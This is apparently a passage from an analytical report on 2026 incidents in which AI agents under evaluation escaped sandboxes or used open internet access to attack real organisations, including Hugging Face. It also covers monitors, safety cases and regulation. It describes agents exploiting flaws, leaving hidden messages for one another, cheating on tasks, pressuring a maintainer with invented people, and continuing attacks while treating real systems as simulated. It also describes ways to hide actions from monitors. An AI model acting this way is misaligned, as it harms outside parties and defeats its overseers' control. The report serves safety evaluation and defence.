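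OpenAI did not publish how many situations it replayed or what share of misaligned actions the monitor caught. Even if the monitor had caught all of 30 serious misaligned actions in the replays, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 10%, by the rule of three. The developers had also built the safeguards in response to these same kinds of incident, so the replay tested whether they had fixed known problems more than whether the monitor would catch new ones.

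The replays were not exact copies either. The model's choices were partly random and the original environments were imperfectly reconstructed, so the model might not misbehave in the same way each time. Suppose a developer replays 20 situations, the model misbehaves in 12, and the monitor catches 11 of those. The miss rate is one in 12, because the monitor had nothing to catch in the other eight. To calculate that rate, someone has to find all 12 cases independently of the monitor.

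The severity judgements are also debatable. In one of the missed cases, the model ran a command that would have stopped every process it had permission to stop, but the command timed out first. This did little harm, but the same action could be serious in other circumstances. The replay did not measure a false alarm rate, because it used only situations chosen for past misbehaviour. OpenAI was still adjusting the monitor to interrupt users less often.

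This was reasonable evidence for restoring access to a limited group under continued monitoring, but would have been weak evidence for a wider release. On 20 July, the day OpenAI published its account, its investigators linked another group of its agents to a break-in at Hugging Face. Those agents were working in evaluations, which the company's monitors did not cover.

### What OpenAI assumed before the Hugging Face breach

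OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards for these evaluations, so it relied on a sandbox to contain the agents. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the company had "tested and validated" this sandbox. The agents had no direct internet access, but they could download software from an internal package service that did. They found previously unknown flaws in the service and used them to get out of the sandbox.

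OpenAI's technical report on the incident describes a series of warnings before the breach:

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| May | Left messages for one another in the package service and reached the internet | An internal team noticed some of this late in the month |
| 27 June | Probed the research network | Responders traced the activity to an evaluation and advised that they did not need to stop it |
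| 4–7 July | Overloaded the package service, which they already controlled | Rebuilt the service, blocked the known routes and resumed evaluations |
| 8 July | Reached the internet again | |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | |
| 19–20 July | Gained control of an OpenAI research cluster | Received a security alert, stopped the evaluations and made the connection to Hugging Face |

The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, three days before the alert that led OpenAI to its own agents.

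Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed several warnings and failed to act on others. The clearest example is the alert on 27 June. Responders knew that agents were using the package service as a message board and a route through the network, but the evaluation continued. The leaders who handled the outage in July did not realise what the message board meant. Their repairs closed the routes they knew about, but the agents found another within about a day of restarting.

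Some of the tasks may have been impossible. The evaluation had 898 tasks, including 198 (22%) that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the incident. Agents with more computing power for reasoning were more likely to take part.

Most of the agents had already obtained the right answer to their task by cheating. But they had read that the public version of the test checks how a model got its answer, so they kept attacking Hugging Face to pass that check. OpenAI's version of the test did not include that check.

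OpenAI has since begun moving risky code into stronger sandboxes with two independent layers of network controls, and is building tools that use its own models to attack these barriers regularly. It now requires monitoring of the model's written reasoning in all reinforcement learning and all evaluations that involve tools and a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. This reverses the default of 27 June, when the evaluation kept running because nobody saw a need to stop it. OpenAI later proposed safety cases for major training runs.

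Two outside organisations also investigated the agents' behaviour: METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July. That period includes the breach, but not the warnings in May, the decision of 27 June or most of the later attack on OpenAI's own systems. In their 91-page report, they could therefore assess the agents' behaviour much more fully than OpenAI's response to it.

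### Anthropic's open connection

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own cybersecurity evaluations for agents that had reached the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 runs and found six in which Claude models had broken into real systems belonging to three organisations. The models were doing capture-the-flag exercises, which required them to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Irregular, a company that tests models for several developers, had built the environments.

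- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target, and gained access to several hundred rows of live data. In all four runs, the model recognised that the system was real but continued.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, and 15 real systems ran it. The model then used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's infrastructure.
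- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

Anthropic told the models in their instructions that they had no internet access. Anthropic and Irregular both thought this was true, but a configuration error had left the connection open. They had not carefully checked every route to the internet before the evaluations began. OpenAI's sandbox had failed because of flaws nobody knew about, but here, trying to load an outside web page from the test machines would probably have exposed the problem.

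Anthropic also generally reviewed only a sample of evaluation transcripts, after the runs had ended. If six runs in 141,006 contain a break-in, a random sample of 1,000 has about a 4% chance of including one. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company had been "largely relying on a single layer of defense", namely the configuration of the test environment.

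While gathering transcripts for METR, Anthropic found a set that the large search had missed, which included a fourth incident from January 2026. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An automated scan flagged 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. This search found all four known incidents again but no others as serious, which is good evidence that few or none were left to find in those records.

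Other developers relied on the same testing company. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that models from Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI all compromised outside organisations during tests with Irregular. OpenAI also attributes its incident there to a misconfigured environment. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* says that internet access was "unintentionally made available". The company stresses that no model escaped from a sandbox, which is true, but the models didn't need to escape because they already had internet access. More worrying for the developers, three separate testing programmes could fail together because they depended on the same supplier.

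### How Anthropic revised its account

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to misalignment, because the models had apparently believed they were in a simulation. It also took some comfort from the research model's decision to stop. In September, after a closer analysis, Anthropic said it should not have used the models' writing to make such strong claims about what they believed.

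Its researchers re-ran the models from particular points in the transcripts, sometimes after changing the evidence the models saw. When they made it clearer to Mythos 5 that it was not in a simulation, it became more likely to acknowledge possible harm but still continued the attack. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. When they re-ran the research model from the point where it had originally stopped, it stopped again only about 5.5% of the time, so the original run had made it look much more cautious than it was. A replay that runs each situation only once can mislead a developer in the same way.

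Anthropic now asks outside testers to keep their sandboxes off the internet by default and to verify the isolation before every evaluation. It also asks them, before starting, to have the model try to escape under close supervision and to confirm that each task has a solution. If an evaluation needs internet access, Anthropic will work with the tester to determine whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that goes out of bounds.

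The instructions must also state which systems a model may attack. Testers should write "You should not access the internet" rather than "You do not have internet access", because an instruction still applies if the sandbox fails. A model that is told it has no access and then finds an open connection may take this as further evidence that everything it sees is part of a simulation.

For its own evaluations, Anthropic has added a classifier that looks for attempts to escape and for unexpected internet access. It blocks any such action, ends the task and alerts a human.

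### AISI's 122 runs

AISI deliberately gave its agents internet access because it wanted to test the models under the conditions a human attacker would have, and because the agents needed to download tools. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs of a simulated break-in with seven models. AISI had also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers for these runs. In ten runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Mythos 5 took 17 of these, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took two, in one of its 35 runs.

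In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but said harm was sometimes only narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on people being vigilant.

AISI's sandbox kept the agents away from AISI's other systems, and no agent tried to break out. But the sandbox could not protect people outside it, whom the agents reached through the internet connection AISI had allowed. AISI had judged this risk acceptable with earlier models and says it did not revisit the decision quickly enough as models improved. It also had not thought it needed to tell models with alignment training to stay within bounds on the internet.

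AISI had no monitor designed to watch the evaluation as it ran. On 28 July, its general security monitoring detected unusual data transfers, and staff stopped every run within an hour. The agents' unsanctioned activity had begun on 25 July.

Errors in some of the task instructions had led agents to conclude that they could not succeed without going out of bounds. Similarly, OpenAI's agents misbehaved mostly on tasks that no model had solved, and some of Anthropic's agents could not reach their intended targets. But impossible tasks do not fully explain the misbehavior, because some of AISI's agents broke the rules even when they had the instructions they needed to solve the task as intended.

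About one in 12 of AISI's runs involved unsanctioned action, compared with six in 141,006 at Anthropic. These rates are not directly comparable, because AISI gave its agents an open connection throughout and the two organizations used different tasks and mixes of models. But the gap shows that a low rate can be misleading if most of the runs gave agents little opportunity to do harm.

AISI now requires testers to justify internet access for each evaluation. It is also adding finer network controls, live monitoring that can block actions, and checks that each task has a permitted solution.

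### Tests built from the incidents

Anthropic's pre-release tests had not shown that Mythos 5 would behave this badly. Anthropic had never tested a cybersecurity exercise that had no permitted solution and gave conflicting evidence about whether it was real. After the incidents, it built simulations of its own cases and those of AISI and OpenAI, and added them to its standard tests.

In the capture-the-flag scenario, which used 150 runs, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action 82% of the time. The newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so 31% and 33% of the time. Anthropic cautions against treating these as rates for real use, because an AI auditor was trying to provoke the behaviour. In every harmful run, the model also described the situation in its reasoning as fake in some way, this time correctly. The test therefore can't show for certain how the newer models would act against a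 real company.

Another scenario gave models coding tasks that they could not complete without probing or breaking out of a simulated sandbox. Mythos 5 tried to do so in 59% of runs and Mythos 5.1 in none. Anthropic calls Mythos 5 the worst of its production models across all the scenarios, but its figures show that the older Sonnet 4.6 tried more often in this one, in 70% of runs. Sonnet 4.6 had taken severely harmful actions in only 27% of the capture-the-flag runs, so a model's result in one incident-derived test may not reliably predict its result in another.

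None of Anthropic's production models attacked Hugging Face in a simplified simulation of that incident. On its own, this result could mean that the simulation was unable to provoke an attack from any model. But Anthropic also tested a version of Opus 4.8 that it had deliberately trained on tasks that reward cheating, and this version attacked in 38% of runs. The simulation can therefore at least detect a model with a strong tendency of this kind.

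### Monitors on recorded incidents

OpenAI already had monitors that might have caught the Hugging Face agents, but they did not run on the evaluations involved in the incident. OpenAI had concentrated on monitoring coding work. It published an account of its monitor for internal coding agents in March 2026, and before the breach its monitors covered most internal use of these agents and many of its major training runs.

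Afterwards, OpenAI tested its monitors on the records and concluded that its current system would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. But OpenAI had already used its investigation to improve detection of this kind of behaviour, so the result is weak evidence of how early the system would notice a different kind of attack. A page also helps only if someone acts on it. Responders had already received an alert about these evaluations on 27 June, so the new 30-minute rule may matter as much as the better monitor.

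Recorded incidents are still valuable test cases, because they contain long stretches of real misbehaviour that a test designer might never have imagined. OpenAI published work in October 2026 on testing monitors against both recorded and simulated incidents. Anthropic had run several of its safeguards on its first three incidents, with very uneven results:

| Safeguard | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.7 | Research model |
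|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Auto mode: actions blocked | 66% | 55% | 7% |
| Offline monitor: actions flagged | about 1% | about 50% | Incident flagged, no rate given |
| Cyber classifiers: turns flagged | over 40% | over 40% | over 40% |

Auto mode is a feature of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, in which a classifier checks each proposed action before it happens. The classifier did badly on the research model's run, possibly because the run looked like an ordinary capture-the-flag exercise, which Anthropic had told it not to block.

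The offline monitor uses another Claude model to read transcripts afterwards. It would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because it accepted that model's repeated claim that everything was simulated. When Anthropic showed the monitor only the messages, actions and results, without the reasoning, the share of actions it flagged rose from about 1% to about 50%. But removing the reasoning would not always help. The monitor flagged the research model's incident largely because that model's reasoning described the harm. A developer could run the monitor both with and without the reasoning, but this would take more computing power and probably produce more false alarms.

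The cyber classifiers have the most consistent results, but they are meant to stop users from launching cyberattacks, and in capture-the-flag exercises the model is instructed to launch them. Those instructions triggered the classifiers before the model had done anything wrong. Anthropic doesn't use the classifiers in these evaluations because they would flag so many legitimate runs. The results therefore show that the classifiers would have stopped the exercises, but not that they can tell a permitted attack from a forbidden one.

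Anthropic also reports that its new live monitors reliably catch the behaviour seen in the incidents, but it built them in response to those incidents.

In November 2026, AISI found that a monitor's measured miss rate rose from under 1% to 23% when the test attacks were better prepared.

### Outside reviewers inside OpenAI

Testing a monitor on recorded incidents cannot show whether agents could keep their actions from reaching it. METR and Redwood Research looked for ways agents could do this in a separate review of OpenAI's monitoring between 21 July and 11 August. Each organization sent one researcher, with access to OpenAI's internal code and documents and to some of its technical staff.

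External evaluators published a summary of their pilot review of OpenAI's AI monitoring system on 22 October. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, they found several new vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. They also found a possible way for OpenAI's coding agents to get around security restrictions and act with their users' full permissions.

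OpenAI told the reviewers that it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the fixes. A repaired monitor needs the same kind of test that found the flaw, because OpenAI's July repairs to its package service lasted only about a day once evaluations resumed.

The public also knows less about the flaws than OpenAI does. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but METR and Redwood agreed to publish only a broad summary, and OpenAI could remove sensitive information from it. METR and Redwood could not independently disclose what OpenAI removed, and said they expected more transparency in future reviews. Anthropic's agreement with METR gives investigators access to transcripts from outside the period of Anthropic's incidents and allows Anthropic employees to share confidential information with the investigators.

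The review covered OpenAI's monitoring up to and including 21 July, and the company was already expanding the system while the researchers were there. OpenAI claims that the version in use in late August would have caught the Hugging Face agents more than a day in advance, but the reviewers had not assessed that version.

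## Deciding when the tests are enough: safety cases and evaluation plans

When OpenAI resumed its evaluations in July 2026, it wrongly judged that the repairs to its package service were good enough. Developers face similar decisions before each training run and release, and test results alone don't settle them. Someone has to write down what a safeguard must achieve, then explain why the results show that it does.

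### AISI's five steps

AISI recommends a written procedure for evaluating safeguards against misuse, and supplies a template of questions for developers to answer:

1. State the requirements. The developer turns a usage rule, such as a ban on cyberattacks, into a requirement that the safeguards prevent users from carrying them out. It also records which attackers it has in mind and what it assumes about them.
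2. List the planned safeguards. These include safeguards that work on people who already have access, safeguards that keep people out, and "maintenance safeguards", which keep the others effective over time. A programme for finding and patching new jailbreaks would be one.
3. Document the evidence. This can include red teaming of single safeguards or the whole system, results on fixed test sets, and automated attacks. Outsiders should gather some of the evidence or check what the developer has gathered.
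4. Plan regular reassessments, because people may discover new jailbreaks after release.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient. The developer writes a justification, shares it with outsiders for criticism and, ideally, publishes a version with sensitive details removed.

A developer that writes the requirement before testing cannot quietly adjust it to fit the results. The safeguards tested in Anthropic's public contest, for example, would have met a requirement of five days without a universal jailbreak but failed a requirement of seven. AISI does not say which requirement a developer should choose. The choice depends on how much harm a jailbreak would do, so the developer has to work out how hours of red teaming relate to real-world harm.

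### Measuring the effort to defeat a safeguard

A safety case makes this connection by dividing a broad safety claim into smaller ones that people can check. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*. For a weak AI model, the argument can simply be that the model lacks the skills to do the harm, which *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, calls an inability case. Once a model has those skills, the developer needs a control case, which depends on the safeguards.

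In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) work through a control case for a hypothetical assistant that could help novices cause large-scale harm. They measure how long people take to get past the safeguards, then estimate how many attackers would give up before succeeding.

Experts on the threat first write a set of requests that an attacker would need answered. Red teamers try to get the answers from the protected assistant, in any order, while the developer records how many they have obtained and how long it took. As in Anthropic's bounty, a grader compares each answer with the unprotected assistant's. To keep the estimate cautious, the red teamers should be more skilled than the novices they represent and have at least as much information. They should earn more if they succeed and should not own shares in the developer.

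The developer tests account bans separately, because red teamers who kept losing their accounts would have less time to look for weaknesses. In the main test, red teamers keep their accounts but get a notice and a time penalty when the system would have banned them. Another team determines the length of the penalty by trying to open new accounts despite identity checks.

The hypothetical developer updates its safeguards every 24 hours to block newly discovered jailbreaks. A real attacker can use only a few answers a day, but a red teamer with a universal jailbreak might get through the whole list before the next update. During the test, the developer therefore also updates the safeguards after every three successful requests.

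### From effort to expected harm

Clymer and colleagues put the results into an "uplift model", which estimates how much harm the assistant adds. The expected harm per year is

R = aD ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here a is the number of attempts per year and D is the average damage from a success. p(t) is the chance that an attacker who spends time t succeeds, and f(t) describes how much time attackers are willing to spend. An unprotected assistant raises p(t) because attackers can do the same work sooner, and safeguards delay them again. If getting some set of answers takes three days with the unprotected assistant and evading the safeguards takes another five, the attacker reaches the same chance of success on day eight instead of day three. The added harm is R with the protected assistant minus R with no assistant.

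Suppose an attack requires answers to 50 questions. All the numbers in this example are invented. Red teamers take an average of 1.7 working days per answer, or 85 days in total. They would also lose five accounts, each of which takes three days to replace. Evading the safeguards therefore takes 100 working days, or 20 weeks.

Experts supply the other inputs. Novices make 100 attempts a year. Every 10 weeks, half of those still trying give up, so the share still trying after t weeks is 2^(−t/10). Anyone who finishes the work has a 5% chance of success, and each success causes $100 million of damage.

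| Situation | Weeks of work needed | Attackers who finish | Expected successes a year | Expected damage a year |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No assistant | 60 | 1.6% | 0.08 | $7.8 million |
| Unprotected assistant | 20 | 25% | 1.25 | $125 million |
| Protected assistant | 40 | 6.25% | 0.31 | $31.3 million |

The safeguards stop three-quarters of the attackers who would otherwise have finished with the assistant's help. With them, the assistant still adds $23.4 million of expected damage a year, compared with $117.2 million without them. If the developer has set a threshold of $25 million, the assistant passes.

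### Which input matters most

The assistant passes by such a small margin that a 10% error in almost any input could reverse the decision. The next table shows the added damage if one input is half or double its original estimate and the others stay the same.

| Input | Original estimate | Added damage if halved | Added damage if doubled |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Attempts per year | 100 | $11.7 million | $46.9 million |
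| Damage per success | $100 million | $11.7 million | $46.9 million |
| Time to evade the safeguards | 20 weeks | $54.7 million | $0 |
| Time for half the attackers to give up | 10 weeks | $1.8 million | $62.5 million |

An error of this size changes the answer most when it is in the estimate of attackers' persistence. That estimate comes from expert opinion, and more red teaming would not improve it because red teaming measures only the time needed to evade the safeguards.

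The number of attempts could matter more than attackers' persistence if the experts are very uncertain about it. With 1,000 attempts instead of 100, the added damage would be $234 million. Greater persistence could never raise the added damage above about $74 million, because extremely determined attackers would mostly have finished without the assistant.

The model also assumes a fixed number of attempts, so it does not count people who try only because the assistant exists. It treats attempts as independent, although one attacker may publish a jailbreak that helps others. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that some of their assumptions are false, but argue that a developer can compensate with cautious estimates. They also warn that too much caution would cause false alarms and burden developers unnecessarily. In this example, doubling the estimated number of attempts would block the release.

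The paper describes this as a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, so I would not read the output as a measurement of risk.

 Its main use is to show which estimates the decision depends on.

### After release

Far more people can attack a system after release than during testing, so Clymer and colleagues add three rules. The developer releases the assistant only if the estimated harm is below the threshold. Red teamers then keep attacking it, sometimes for months, and look for jailbreaks on social media and black markets. If the harm estimate is on course to exceed the threshold, the developer has one month to improve the safeguards or restrict access.

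In the invented example, a universal jailbreak that took no time to use would raise the added damage to $117.2 million a year, but only gradually, because anyone starting from scratch would still need 20 weeks. An attacker who had already spent 34 weeks, though, would have three weeks left instead of six and would finish before a month-long repair was complete. Clymer and colleagues simulated such a jailbreak with their own example numbers and found that the risk took three months to cross the threshold, so a one-month limit was short enough.

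The one-month limit is arbitrary and works only for slow threats. The paper leaves open what a developer should do about attacks that take a few days. A monthly correction would have come far too late for the Hugging Face break-in.

The full safety case also needs claims that developers cannot test with the uplift model. The requests must resemble those of real attackers, the tested safeguards must be no stronger than the deployed ones, and the AI model must behave the same way in testing as in deployment. Clymer and colleagues list only expert assessment as evidence for several claims, including the first. They dismiss the possibility that the model fakes good behaviour during testing, partly because, in 2025, language models did not appear able to do so reliably. A developer making the same claim now would have to address later evidence that models recognise many tests.

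### Testing a substitute

Some failures are too rare or dangerous to wait for, so researchers can use a testbed evaluation, in which they build a system with a known flaw and check whether a safeguard or test detects it. Anthropic did something similar with its cheating version of Opus 4.8.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) described a related approach, proxy validation, in a 2024 paper. If testers cannot safely test a critical AI system, they test a similar but less critical one. The result is useful only if the two systems are alike in the ways that affect the failure being tested for, much as a small model of a reactor must reproduce the right balance of forces.

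NIST's ARIA programme combines three kinds of test. Model testing checks whether an application does what its developer claims, red teaming tries to make it fail, and field testing observes people using it under ordinary conditions. Together, the tests could reveal a safeguard that resists attackers but makes the product frustrating for everyone else. Unlike the misuse safety case, they do not by themselves produce an estimate of harm to compare with a threshold.

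### Safety cases for training

An argument about release comes too late if the model can cause harm during training. In September 2026, OpenAI proposed guidelines for safety cases that cover frontier reinforcement learning. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes their three parts:

- For alignment, developers should avoid rewarding models that exploit flaws in their tasks. They should track whether the model recognises tests, and set limits that block the run. Automated graders should not see the model's step-by-step reasoning, so that training does not teach it to hide that reasoning from monitors.
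- For containment, developers should repeatedly have versions of the model from the training run attack the sandbox, after a safety analysis. They should also test every service the model could reach, such as a stored copy of web pages.
- For monitoring, a live system should catch as many misaligned actions as possible, alert someone on call and pause the run before harm occurs. Developers should store the agents' records in a form that nobody can alter.

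These practices directly address the failures of that summer. Testing every reachable service, for instance, might have exposed the flaws in the package service. But a developer could follow all the practices and still have a monitor that misses too much. To make a safety case, the developer has to argue that together the practices reduce the risk enough. OpenAI describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and doubts that it can yet make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because new abilities can emerge unpredictably.

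The guidelines do not cover deployment. In a later account of its process, OpenAI says it relies more on sandboxes and monitoring during training, when it knows less about the model's alignment, and more on alignment and system-level controls as the model gains wider access. A safety case therefore cannot carry over unchanged from one stage to the next.

### Objections from safety engineers

Feakins and colleagues, who work on safety assurance at the University of York, support safety cases but think AI researchers use the term without following enough of the method. In other industries, engineers begin the safety case early in design and maintain it until the system goes out of use. Many AI safety cases are written after development to justify a release. They contrast this with aircraft engines, which are safe because of decisions made throughout their design, not merely because they passed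 the final tests.

They warn that a safety case written late can become "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise that confirms a decision already made. They also found errors in how AI researchers construct the arguments. For example, one published template includes evidence for the claim that a system poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack, but omits the argument for why that evidence is sufficient.

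This criticism applies only partly to the misuse safety case. Clymer and colleagues spell out the steps of their argument, require testing to continue after release, and describe a safety case as an ongoing process. But they say little about choices made during training. OpenAI's training guidelines address those choices more fully, although they cover only one phase of training.

It is also harder to design the danger out of a language model than out of an engine. Feakins and colleagues give the example of a model that has learned about dangerous weapons from its training data. They accept that developers cannot remove all of this knowledge, and propose safety training and further guardrails. A developer who followed their advice would still have to test how well those measures work.

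Feakins and colleagues report a more basic objection from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, who thinks that safety cases have bad effects on how people reason and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. A team that has to defend a conclusion may indeed stop looking for reasons to doubt it. Safety engineers respond by adding "defeaters", specific reasons why a claim might be false, and trying to rule each one out. In the invented example, one defeater would be that attackers give up more slowly than the experts think.

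Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* that AI developers have practised "safety revisionism" by giving weaker meanings to established terms such as "safety case" and "red teaming". Their main concern is the military use of AI, but much of the argument applies more widely. For example, they object that Google DeepMind's framework uses a safety case to set a target for robustness. In safety engineering, the target is set first, and the safety case then shows that the system meets it.

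They also want numerical targets. Engineers in other industries classify safety functions by how often they fail when needed. At the lowest of four levels, the failure rate is between 1% and 10%, and at the highest it is between 0.001% and 0.01%. OpenAI's reasoning monitor for ChatGPT agent has a miss rate of 16.2%, which would be too high for even the lowest level.

That comparison is somewhat unfair, because OpenAI chose cases that were especially hard. Testing for the highest level would also be difficult, because by the rule of three, a developer would need 30,000 independent trials without a failure just to show a failure rate below 0.01%. Feakins and colleagues likewise expect many of the quantitative methods used in other industries to work poorly for AI.

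The misuse safety case sets its threshold before the evaluation, so the objection about the order does not apply to it. But it does not resolve Khlaaf and Myers West's question of who should choose the threshold. They argue that experts should estimate the risk and that the public should decide, through democratic institutions, how much of it to accept. In the example, the developer chose $25 million, and the people who might suffer the damage had no say.

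### What companies and the law require

Company frameworks mostly leave that choice with the developer. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The definition sets the size of the harm, but "sufficiently" leaves the acceptable probability to OpenAI's judgement. In August 2026, OpenAI was looking to revise the framework, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*.

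Other developers have similar policies. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* finds that the policies it compared include conditions for halting development and deployment if safeguards are inadequate. The policies also typically call for evaluations during training, before deployment and afterwards.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in effect since 1 January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the developer reduces catastrophic risks, how it reviews whether those measures are adequate before deploying a model or using it extensively inside the company, and how it uses outsiders to assess them. The Act counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, a much lower threshold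 than OpenAI's. It doesn't prescribe a particular test or a maximum miss rate.

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate them and to conduct and document adversarial testing. Developers can follow a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, explains how the company meets the Californian and European rules. It covers models that OpenAI has released and, in some cases, internal models that might get around human oversight. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that OpenAI has committed to consider at least every six months whether the safety reports on its most capable models need updating.

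The United States has no equivalent national requirement. On OpenAI's behalf, Lehane (2026) called for mandatory national rules based on what models can do and promised to support state laws until Congress acts, in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*. In December, OpenAI proposed that developers agree on shared capability thresholds and show that their safeguards are adequate before crossing each one. The first check would cover how well people can monitor a model. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), the proposal does not specify where the first threshold should be or what a developer would have to do to pass.
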